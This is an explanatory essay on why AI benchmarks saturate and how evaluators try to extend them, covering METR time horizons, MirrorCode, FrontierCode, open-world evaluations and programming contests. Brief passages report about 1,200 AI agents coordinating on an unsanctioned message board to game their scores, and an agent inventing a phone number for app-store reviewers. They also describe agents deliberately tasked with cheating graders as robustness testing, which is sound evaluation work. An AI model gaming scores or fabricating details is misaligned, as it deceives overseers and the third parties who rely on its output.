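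The written record of each attempt contains information that the score leaves out. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and others, 2026) used only records of solved tasks to predict how models would do on harder ones. A judge model compared the records in pairs, and its predictions had 5.3 times less error than a baseline that assumed every new model was as able as the average older one. That baseline is easy to beat, yet the judge failed to beat it in 4 of 10 tests on past science and mathematics results. Judges from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models, so the method is least reliable when a new kind of model appears.

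Designers can also retire individual tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed eight tasks and repaired 19. Every current model in every major family had solved two of the removed tasks in all five attempts. The first part of the benchmark's version number now changes when evaluators must rerun the models, the second when they only need to regrade old runs, and the third when old results remain valid. Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting such rules for revision and retirement before publishing a benchmark.

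## Extending the scale to tasks that take humans days or weeks

METR's time horizon measure requires tasks that the best models still fail, so METR needs longer tasks as models improve. Many engineers can complete a month-long task, but it is hard to pay several of them to attempt each task in a benchmark under test conditions.

### What a long human baseline costs

Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. In early 2026, a METR researcher estimated that two attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and cost over a million dollars.

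At METR's minimum rate, 3,200 hours cost only $160,000. The total reaches $1 million if specialists charge more than $300 an hour, or if many attempts fail and have to be repeated. About half of METR's earlier timed attempts failed. At that failure rate, two usable times per task would require around 6,400 hours if the failed attempts ran to full length, which would cost $640,000 at $100 an hour. The $1 million estimate therefore looks somewhat high for the human attempts alone, but it is the right order of magnitude, and it excludes the cost of writing and testing the tasks.

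Recruiting people for such long tasks may be harder than funding the work. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would agree to tasks lasting several weeks, since they might have to quit their jobs. Those who agree would also have to work without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers declined to take part, or held back certain work, because they expected AI to make that work faster. Benchmark designers who need to time people working without AI will probably meet the same reluctance.

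Suitable tasks are scarce too. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A long task has to be hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes another fault. METR also wants tasks to be self-contained and automatically checkable. Lee observes that work lasting weeks or months is seldom like this, since it usually involves other people and connects to other work, and its goals may change along the way. A month-long task that meets METR's criteria is therefore probably unusual.

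### Why the upper bound disappeared

In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite, raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The larger suite was soon too limited to measure new models precisely. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart on 8 May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite.

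The interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided. Its lower end is a little less than half the estimate, while its upper end is more than five times the estimate. A model's successes on long tasks show that its horizon cannot be very short, and its failures show that the horizon cannot be very long. When a model fails very few tasks, METR has little evidence for an upper limit.

A simplified example shows how quickly that evidence runs out. Suppose that all 31 long tasks take people exactly 16 hours and that a model tries each one once. With METR's success curve and the slope of 0.6 used earlier, the expected results are:

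| Model's true 50% horizon | Chance of solving a 16-hour task | Expected number solved out of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 44% | 13.6 |
| 24 hours | 59% | 18.2 |
| 48 hours | 72% | 22.4 |
| 96 hours | 83% | 25.6 |
| 192 hours | 90% | 27.8 |
| 384 hours | 94% | 29.1 |

Luck typically changes the number of tasks a model solves by one to three. Doubling the horizon from 12 to 24 hours adds nearly five solved tasks, which is usually enough to notice, but doubling it from 192 to 384 hours adds just over one. A model that solved 28 of the 31 tasks could easily have a horizon of 100 hours or 400. If it solved all 31, there would be no best estimate, because assuming a longer horizon would always make the curve fit the results better.

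In this range, a single task can greatly change a model's estimate. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, which he remembered as about 14.5 hours, to about 8 or 20 hours. METR needed tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours. More short tasks would not have helped, since the model already solved nearly all of those.

### The November 2026 update

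METR published an extended version of its measurements, by Kinniment and colleagues, on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes tasks with much longer estimated human times than the old ones, as well as some that require judgment, on which models do worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

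At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. At the seven-month doubling time METR originally found for 2019 to 2025, they would grow a little more than threefold. The faster pace began before 2026, since METR's original study found almost the same doubling time, 104 days, for models from 2024.

Progress outpaced forecasts that relied on the slower trend. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In April, Lee calculated that if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months, models would complete 40-hour tasks in 2027. Cotra, who works at METR, also guessed in March that colleagues there might struggle to build tasks that could measure the best models through the end of the year. They did produce a longer scale, but at least part of it relies on estimates of how long the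 tasks take humans.

### MirrorCode: rebuilding whole programs

METR also worked with Epoch AI on its *MirrorCode* benchmark, released in June 2026, which can use very large tasks without anyone having to invent them. As in ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild an existing program without its source code or internet access, working from the documentation and from running the original. Unlike in ProgramBench, the model also receives some example tests and, at launch, had no time limit.

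The 25 programs range from small utilities to interpreters for programming languages. A grader runs the model's version on hundreds or thousands of inputs and compares its output with the original's, character by character. On average, 34% of these tests are hidden, so a model cannot pass by storing the expected answers in a table. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if every test passes. It also told an agent to try to cheat, and the agent failed.

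Designers can make such a benchmark harder by choosing a bigger program. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work on MirrorCode, said on an Epoch AI podcast that the same setup could in principle range from ten-line programs to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. The largest programs he had by then were around 100,000 lines long, including Pkl, a programming language that Apple released in 2024.

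At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). According to Import AI (2026), the developers believe the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. No model could yet rebuild the most complex programs.

Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions narrowly missed the benchmark's standard because they failed one of the 2,001 tests, which involved a rarely used command.

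MirrorCode's budgets are unusually large. Attempts on many programming benchmarks cost $1 to $10 each, while one run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. Epoch AI's public leaderboard now limits each attempt to seven days and covers only the 15 medium and large programs, so its scores are not comparable with the 56%.

The programs are open source, so the models had probably seen the code of many of them in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on some they seemed to remember. Memorisation therefore cannot explain all the results, but it may have raised the scores.

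### What is lost when nobody does the task

If Epoch AI's range is right, timing one person on gotree at METR's minimum pay would cost between $4,000 and $34,000, or 16 to 135 times the cost of the model's run. This probably explains why nobody did it. Adamczewski acknowledged the resulting gap in MirrorCode's human times, saying, "We don't have data on this."

The estimates for gotree range from two to seventeen weeks, a factor of 8.5, or just over three doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the uncertainty about this one task is equivalent to about 11 months of AI progress. Such errors partly cancel out across many tasks if they are independent, but not if the estimators share a bias, such as underestimating debugging time.

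There is little evidence on whether estimates of week-long tasks have such a bias. METR could check its earlier guesses only on tasks that people had finished, which were mostly short. Running the same check on month-long tasks would require paying people to attempt them, which the estimates were meant to avoid.

Mixing measured and estimated times can also distort the growth rate. Suppose a suite has accurate times for its short tasks, but its estimates for long tasks are twice the true length. One model has a horizon of 5 hours, measured on the short tasks. A model released a year later has a true horizon of 20 hours, but its reported horizon is 40 because the long-task estimates are too high. The true horizon doubled twice in the year, or every six months, but the reported horizon doubled three times, or every four months. This may not have happened in METR's November update, but the possibility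 is a reason to trust the 3.6-month figure less than the older growth rates, which relied more on measured times.

Having a person attempt a task can also expose ambiguous instructions or faulty tests, and repeated attempts show how often skilled humans fail. MirrorCode avoids some of these problems because the original program defines the correct output, and Epoch AI says the tasks contain enough information to be fair. MirrorCode still lacks evidence of how a person would perform under the same rules.

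Designers with a limited budget could time a few randomly chosen long tasks and use the results to correct the estimates for the rest. Even five or six measured times would reveal a large bias shared by the estimates, but they would do little to correct errors specific to individual tasks.

### Safety decisions that rest on what a model cannot do

A missing upper bound on a model's abilities is a nuisance when ranking models, but it can remove the main evidence for safety decisions. Several AI companies have policies that require stronger precautions once a model has certain dangerous abilities. To release a model without those precautions, a company has to argue that the model lacks those abilities. Companies could previously support that argument with low scores on hard tests.

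Anthropic had used automated tests to show that earlier models were below the next threshold in its policy, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests. The company therefore asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and they said no.

The survey had an advantage over a benchmark because the researchers could judge the model on the actual work, including the parts that no script can grade. But only 16 people took part, they worked for the company whose product they were judging, and outsiders could not repeat the exercise. "Fully automate" is also a demanding standard, since a model could do most of a junior researcher's work and speed up everyone else's without meeting it.

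Even a precise time horizon would have been a weak upper bound on what a model can do. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon describes an average over tasks, and the model may be unusually good at the dangerous one.

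Results also depend on how much computing the evaluator pays for. A model that fails to rebuild a program on a $10 budget might succeed with $250, so the failure shows only what the model can do for $10. While MirrorCode was in development, Adamczewski's best guess was that models could finish even its 100,000-line programs if allowed to generate enough text. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability should therefore spend at least as much as someone trying to misuse the model could.

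Anthropic's policy has since moved away from tests of this kind, at least for AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold in the July 2026 version. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to advance at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating that research. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

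Cotra based that view partly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR received confidential information of a kind that no public benchmark contains. However, Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it described what was missing. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, whereas anyone can rerun a public benchmark. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence, so more access did not produce as clear a limit on capability as a failed test once did.

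### Whether benchmark builders can keep up

The METR researcher who estimated the cost of the 50 tasks expects the problem to get worse. Harder benchmarks cost more and take longer to build, and models may master them before they are finished. If AI keeps improving at the current rate, the researcher thinks it likely that by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will rule out dangerous abilities in the best models.

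Adamczewski and Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, are more optimistic. They accept that costs will rise but expect the benefits to rise too, because knowing what an AI can do matters more when the AI is powerful. Adamczewski argues that if every existing benchmark were saturated, the one team with an unsaturated benchmark would have something extremely valuable. Burnham suggests judging benchmark budgets as a share of AI companies' revenue, a standard by which a million dollars for human baselines is not much.

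They also think that designers can work more cleverly. Burnham recommends trying a sample task on a current model before building anything, then publishing small sets early instead of polishing a large one for months. Designers can also add more people where the work divides easily. Adamczewski guesses that AI already doubles the speed of development, but admits that people are bad at estimating this. Burnham cites GPQA as a benchmark that was worth the effort. It took many experts to build and lasted about two years, even though reasoning models arrived during that time and immediately saturated some mathematics benchmarks.

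MirrorCode offers some evidence for both sides. A small team with few full-time engineers built it, the best model scored only 56%, and the team can add larger programs. But Adamczewski had expected the tasks to be very hard, and models mastered many of the early ones during development.

Money seems unlikely to stop the method in the near future. Time is a more serious constraint, because one person's attempt cannot be divided among twenty people. At 40 hours a week, a 160-hour task takes four weeks, which is manageable. A 600-hour task takes 15 weeks, about as long as horizons now take to double. Starting from a horizon of one work week, models would reach tasks of that length after about four doublings, or 14 months. For longer tasks, horizons would at least double while a designer waited for a human to finish, so the designer would have to choose tasks for models with horizons at least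 twice as long as those of current models.

The two sides also want different things from a benchmark. Burnham considers a benchmark useful even if models score 100% on the day of its release, because the result replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite finding. That holds for someone tracking what AI can do, but a company that has to show its model is not dangerous cannot use a perfect score to do so. Better-funded benchmarks could restore an upper bound only if the models lack the ability in question, since any accurate test, however well funded, will show the ability in a model that has it.

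## Changing the kind of difficulty

Designers can make tasks harder without making them longer by choosing work that people still do better than models. Much of that work is hard for a program to check. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for answers that pass a check. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise a model for it.

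This approach keeps the human advantage from the classic recipe Epoch AI described, but gives up easy grading, clear instructions, or both. People can still write a reference solution, set a human baseline and explain what is wrong with a bad answer. But their opinions now also decide what counts as a good answer, and they don't always agree, so the grader becomes the weakest part of the benchmark.

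### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

Hidden tests check what a patch does, but maintainers also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated files alone. In March 2026, METR published a study of how much maintainers' judgments differ from test results on SWE-bench Verified.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed. METR also included 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged at the time, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

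The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR treated that rate as the human level and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with patches accepted on 34% of the tasks got an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower on average with the maintainers than with the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these had bugs that the tests had missed, and others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The tests rarely rejected valid patches. The 31 failing patches covered 27 tasks, and METR found a valid patch for only one of those tasks.

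METR does not read the gap as a limit on what models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. The maintainers also ignored missing tests, which helped the models, but they may have recognised some of the human patches, which would have helped the humans.

The correction for human disagreement is imprecise. With only 47 human patches, the 95% confidence interval around 68% is about 55% to 81%. A model with a raw acceptance rate of 25% could therefore have an adjusted score from 31% to 46%. METR's published intervals omit this uncertainty.

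The maintainers rated about 85% of the merged human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so their rejections of those patches were mostly over minor problems. When METR counted patches that met this lower standard as passing, the models' scores were still about half of their test scores, so strictness about details does not explain the gap.

A benchmark graded by maintainers might also last longer, if models improve more slowly by that standard. METR found that models' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly under maintainer grading than on the tests, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

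### FrontierCode

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' question. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by more than 20 open-source developers for projects they maintain. Each task took over 40 hours to prepare, for a total of more than 6,000 hours.

Maintainers can't read every patch from every run, so they wrote their standards down in advance as a list of criteria, called a rubric. Software then applies the rubric in several ways:

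- Hidden tests check the patch's behaviour. A model can first adapt them to the names the agent chose, which avoids false failures like the one over `get_annotation`.
- The agent has to write its own tests, and these must fail on the original code. Otherwise they would not detect the problem.
- Limits on the files and lines changed catch patches that do more than the request asked for.
- A model reads the patch and judges its style and design against the maintainer's written instructions.

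Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. A patch that passes every blocker earns a weighted score for the criteria it meets. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, failing a blocker only caps the score.

One task is to add a function called `LOG_WARNING`, which sends warnings to the error output with a prefix, and to use it for every warning message. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently printed the first line of a multi-line warning through the new function and the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so testing the output can't distinguish this patch from a better one. But if a programmer later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, the message will be split between two places, and one of the blockers rules out the patch for that reason. The objection is sound, but another maintainer might have merged the patch and fixed the lines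 afterwards. The instructions don't cover multi-line warnings.

In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score, 51.8% on the full set. It scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50, where GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Cognition led its announcement with the 13.4% figure, but the three Opus scores imply that it averaged about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. The easiest third of the benchmark therefore had little room left to measure improvement on the day it came out. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

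The hard tasks need smaller patches than the tasks in DeepSWE, where the best models score over 70%, so size doesn't explain their difficulty. The scoring rule accounts for part of the difference, because an agent that fails one blocker gets no credit for anything else it did well.

Lu and colleagues report no human score. Each task's author had to write four solutions of different quality, and Cognition's researchers solved a random subset of the tasks to check that they were fair. These steps show that good solutions exist, but not how well a skilled contributor would score without seeing the rubric. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had merged, so such a contributor would probably score well below 100%. Without a human baseline, nobody can tell how much of the gap between 13.4% and 100% a better model could close and how much reflects one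 maintainer's taste.

To reduce grading errors, Cognition had task authors try to pass with deliberately bad solutions and fail with good ones, and had Devin look for ways to cheat the rubric. The company advertises 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but it describes the figure as covering only false passes in one place and all misclassifications in another. Keeping the tasks private protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the figure. A later version of the benchmark gives zero to any run flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

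### Designing evaluations and weighing arguments

The judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, are relevant to automating AI research, which requires deciding what is worth doing before doing it.

For one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR employees considered none of them useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if a design can clear METR's bar without being good enough to use, or if "none" refers mainly to older models. The reported change over the year is better evidence than either verdict alone, and it suggests that the human lead in this skill is shrinking quickly.

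For another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the same material in its September pre-release test of Opus 5.5, since one of the five tasks in that test was a dataset of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). Such a task is easy to grade once the human ratings exist, because a program can compare the model's ratings with them. But if human ratings are the answer key, a model that judged an argument better than the raters did would lose marks for it. The task could then measure models' progress only up to the human level.

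Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. METR can rerun an old model on new, automatically graded tasks at any time, but when people do the grading, it also has to make sure that this year's graders are as strict as last year's.

### Difficulty that comes from other people

Designers can also make the instructions less complete while keeping the answer easy to check. *Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a task's technical difficulty from its organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is what remains when a worker has a clear goal, all the information they need and permission to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to get those things from other people.

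Their example is a human resources employee who has to determine some staff members' official service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are spread over a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources may conflict, some information may be confidential, and with a deadline, it matters whom the employee asks first. A benchmark could still grade the final date automatically, but it would also need to detect whether the agent leaked confidential information along the way.

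Barres and colleagues describe six sources of organisational difficulty:

- One activity depends on another.
- Different people hold different parts of the information.
- Someone else has the authority to decide.
- Steps have to happen in a certain order or by a certain time.
- The people involved want different things.
- Conditions change while the work is under way.

They looked for these features in 522 prominent benchmarks and found that 118 (23%) are presented as including at least one. Even those cover a narrow range. Authority is usually a written policy, information is usually a set of documents the model has to reconcile, and work with colleagues is almost absent.

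The survey shows that designers have neglected this kind of difficulty, but not that models are bad at it. METR's earlier work gives some reason to expect that they are, since models did worse on its "messier" tasks. On the other hand, Barres and colleagues cite an incident from July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board to game their scores. Two of the four authors work at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI models, so they have a commercial interest in demand for new kinds of benchmark.

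Somebody has to play the colleagues. Hiring people for every run would be slow and expensive, and no two runs would be alike. Designers usually have a language model play them instead, but nobody has established whether simulated people behave enough like real ones. An agent might learn to work with a simulated finance department that is more patient and consistent than a real one.

### A few long tasks, studied closely

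Kapoor and colleagues propose giving up both easy grading and a controlled setting. In their "open-world evaluations", an agent works on one or a few real tasks, often for days, and experts read the record of what it did. Evaluators may step in if the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. Kapoor and colleagues define the term loosely enough to include MirrorCode, although a program grades it.

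In the first experiment, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. This meant signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review. The agent succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that was for programming, and nearly all the rest was spent repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

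A pass/fail score would have shown one success. The log also recorded that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers and changed its approach partway through to save money. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because app stores may soon have to deal with agents that submit apps in bulk.

The best argument for the method is its use as an early warning. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can do a task at all needs only one well-documented success, so they can spend far more on it than on each of 500 benchmark tasks. Anthropic, for example, spent about $20,000 having agents write a C compiler.

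The same design makes the results useless for ranking models. An agent that succeeds in only 5% of its attempts may happen to succeed on the first, so a single success is little evidence of reliability. A single failure is equally weak evidence that the agent can't do the task. Kapoor and colleagues accept that runs of one agent can differ more than agents differ from each other. Repeating the test a year later doesn't solve the problem, because the internet will have changed and may by then contain the answer. Experts also have to judge the result, and the records can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so even careful readers will miss things.

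Human help also makes it harder to tell how much of an achievement to credit to the agent. The achievement is still the agent's if an evaluator resets a password, but suggesting which error to look at next makes it partly the evaluator's. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want evaluators to document every intervention, along with the costs and the logs.

### Comparing the new scores with the old

Models reach human level in different skills at different times. By June 2026, a model had passed the tests on 95% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best score on FrontierCode's hardest third was 13.4%. A designer who has run out of one kind of human-solvable task may still have plenty of another.

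But the new scores don't extend the old scale. METR's time horizons depend on a fixed definition of success, and writing a patch that takes a maintainer an hour becomes a different task when the maintainer decides by taste whether it passes. A lower score on a new benchmark can come from harder work, a stricter standard or graders who disagree with each other, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

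A designer who changes the grader could separate these causes the way METR's study of maintainers did, by applying both graders to the same work and including human solutions as a control. The new graders would judge a sample of old answers mixed with human solutions, without knowing which were human. Scores on the old answers would show how much stricter the new standard is, and scores on the human solutions would show how well a competent person does under it. If two people graded some of the same answers, the designer could also measure how much they disagree.

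As with errors in estimated task times, random disagreement between graders averages out over many tasks, but a shared preference does not. If every maintainer of a project likes a certain style, a model that writes in that style will score higher on every task, whether or not its code is better.

Grading by hand is also hard to sustain. Experts were meant to grade GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, but evaluators commonly report results from a version graded by a language model. FrontierCode's maintainers wrote rubrics so that software could apply their judgment thousands of times. The rubrics make the benchmark affordable, but they also give developers a template for automatic checks to train models against, and models have improved fastest on work with such checks.

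## What fails when no human can solve or check the task

Designers who switch to a new kind of difficulty still need people who do the work better than models. Programming contests have hardly any such people left. They also record what each person solved and how long it took, so they show clearly what happens to a measurement when human solvers run out.

### Kinds of human ceiling

The hardest task that people can manage depends on who they are and how much time they have. On 21 November 2026, 519 contestants in the top division of a Codeforces contest had two hours to solve seven problems. One problem was to write a program that works out who wins a game in which two players take turns using their pieces to knock out each other's. Eleven contestants submitted a solution, and only the eventual winner of the contest got it right, with ten minutes left. The problem was close to the limit of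 what an expert can do in two hours, but it was still within experts' ability, since the authors of Codeforces problems prepare solutions in advance.

Even when humans can solve every task, a benchmark may cover more fields than any one person knows. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A leading expert in the right field could typically solve one in about a day or less, but Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. No single person could therefore provide a human baseline for the whole test.

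A team can solve harder tasks than any of its members could alone. Teams of contributors built the larger programs in ProgramBench over several years, but no single engineer could be expected to write one in a month.

People also have separate limits on which tasks they can write, solve and check. One of the physics problems gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. The person who sets such a problem can start from the equation, and so knows the answer without solving the problem. Checking can be the hardest of the three. A programmer may finish a large program in a few months, but no one, including the programmer, may be able to tell whether it is free of bugs.

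The Codeforces problem shows how checking can fall short. 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), a Chinese media test, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in 15 and a half, each working only on this problem. The testers checked both programs against a slow one that tries every possible line of play, but it could only handle games with up to four pieces a side. For larger games, they could only compare the two models' answers with each other. The answers agreed, but both programs relied on the same rule about the largest pieces, so an error in that rule could have affected both. The testers did not submit the programs to Codeforces, whose tests cover larger games.

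### The contests of 2025 and 2026

At the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, the main programming contest for university teams, 139 teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. The best team solved 11, according to the results site CPHOF. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, which would have put it in second place. Gemini solved Problem C, which no team solved, in less than half an hour. The problem was to fill reservoirs through a network of ducts as quickly as possible. Student teams solved both problems that Gemini missed. The organisers confirmed that Gemini's solutions were correct but did not examine the system that produced them.

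The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), GPT-5 solved 11 and an experimental model solved the last. The system could run code but had no internet access.

The ICPC has no 2026 result yet. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave November 2026 as the date of the next finals, but ICPC now lists them for April 2027.

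The AtCoder World Tour Finals have a heuristic division, where contestants compete for the highest score on an open-ended problem, and an algorithm division, where they have to find exact and efficient solutions. In 2025, Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, won the heuristic division after ten hours, finishing 9.5% ahead of OpenAI's model (GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* gives both scores). OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

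A year later, OpenAI's system won both. *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best human. None of the 12 finalists solved problem C or E. The system solved C within an hour but needed about three hours for D, which at least one person solved. So even among the hardest problems in the contest, the order of difficulty differed for people and the model.

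For the heuristic problem, Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. If the guess is right, the system beat what people can do in the time allowed, but people could have caught up within a week or so.

An AI system also outscored the best contestant at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports 535.4 points out of 600 for the system and 498.27 for the contestant. The system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. Its developers had built it for this contest, so the result is weaker evidence about programming in general than a similar score from a model not built for it would be.

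### Why ratings against humans stop working

A contest rating is an estimate of how often one contestant finishes ahead of another. In the Elo formula, which Codeforces ratings resemble, a contestant rated R beats one rated S with probability 1/(1 + 10^((S − R)/400)). Only the difference between the two ratings matters. For a model that competes repeatedly against the best human, the formula gives:

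| Model's lead in rating points | Chance of finishing ahead | Expected defeats in 50 contests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 |
| 200 | 76% | 12 |
| 400 | 91% | 4.5 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.5 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 0.05 |

Suppose a model wins all 50 contests. At 95% confidence, its lead is at least about 480 points, but the results set no upper limit on it. Similarly, solving every long task sets no upper limit on a model's time horizon. A second model that also won all 50 contests would get the same estimate, even if it were far stronger.

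The score also has a maximum. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC, so it could not have scored higher, and in tests on earlier AtCoder contests it typically solved every problem in under an hour. Solving times can still separate two models with full marks, but they measure speed on problems both can solve.

Organisers could set harder problems, but a contest also has to rank its human contestants. Two hours into the 2026 AtCoder algorithm final, none of the finalists had solved more than one problem. If a contest were hard enough to distinguish between the best models, most of the humans might score zero, and a model's rating would then no longer depend on how well the humans did.

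### Four conditions, applied to software

Marro and colleagues use the term "post-comprehension regime" for when the usual benchmarks can no longer measure significant improvement in the best models. They list four conditions, at least one of which holds in this regime. Their experiments are in mathematics, but each condition has a counterpart in software.

First, people can't reliably write questions at the frontier. In software, engineers would keep proposing tasks that the latest model solves in trial runs. They might still finish the benchmark, but with tasks that are unfair instead of hard. A designer can detect this early by recording every draft, including the rejected ones. If one draft in three was hard enough last year and only one in thirty is this year, the engineers are running out of ideas. The designer should then examine what makes the surviving drafts hard.

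The second condition is that no trustworthy answer key exists, because people can't verify a reference answer supplied by a model. Suppose a team wants a database crash-recovery task that none of its engineers could solve. A model writes the reference solution, and the team bases the hidden tests on how that solution behaves. If the reference solution loses data after one rare kind of crash, the tests may require the same loss, and a solution that preserves the data would then fail.

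To notice this, the designer can have several models solve the task independently and ask engineers to investigate every disagreement with the key. If the key is wrong more often than the models, it is no longer the better authority. If the engineers can't tell which answer is right, the task has no usable key. Agreement is not enough to establish that a key is right. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which presents a set of unsolved research questions, warns that evaluators may share errors, so their agreement does not reveal how often they are wrong.

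Under the third condition, nobody can evaluate an answer as a whole. Tests cover only some of a program's behaviour, and a reviewer who reads the code can catch some of the faults they miss. Nobody can carefully read 100,000 lines for every model and every run, so programs with serious faults will pass. The designer can measure how much reviewers miss by planting ten known faults in good submissions and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find two, their approval of the other submissions means little. Reviewers may still be able to settle a dispute about a single line, and Marro and colleagues base their protocol on this.

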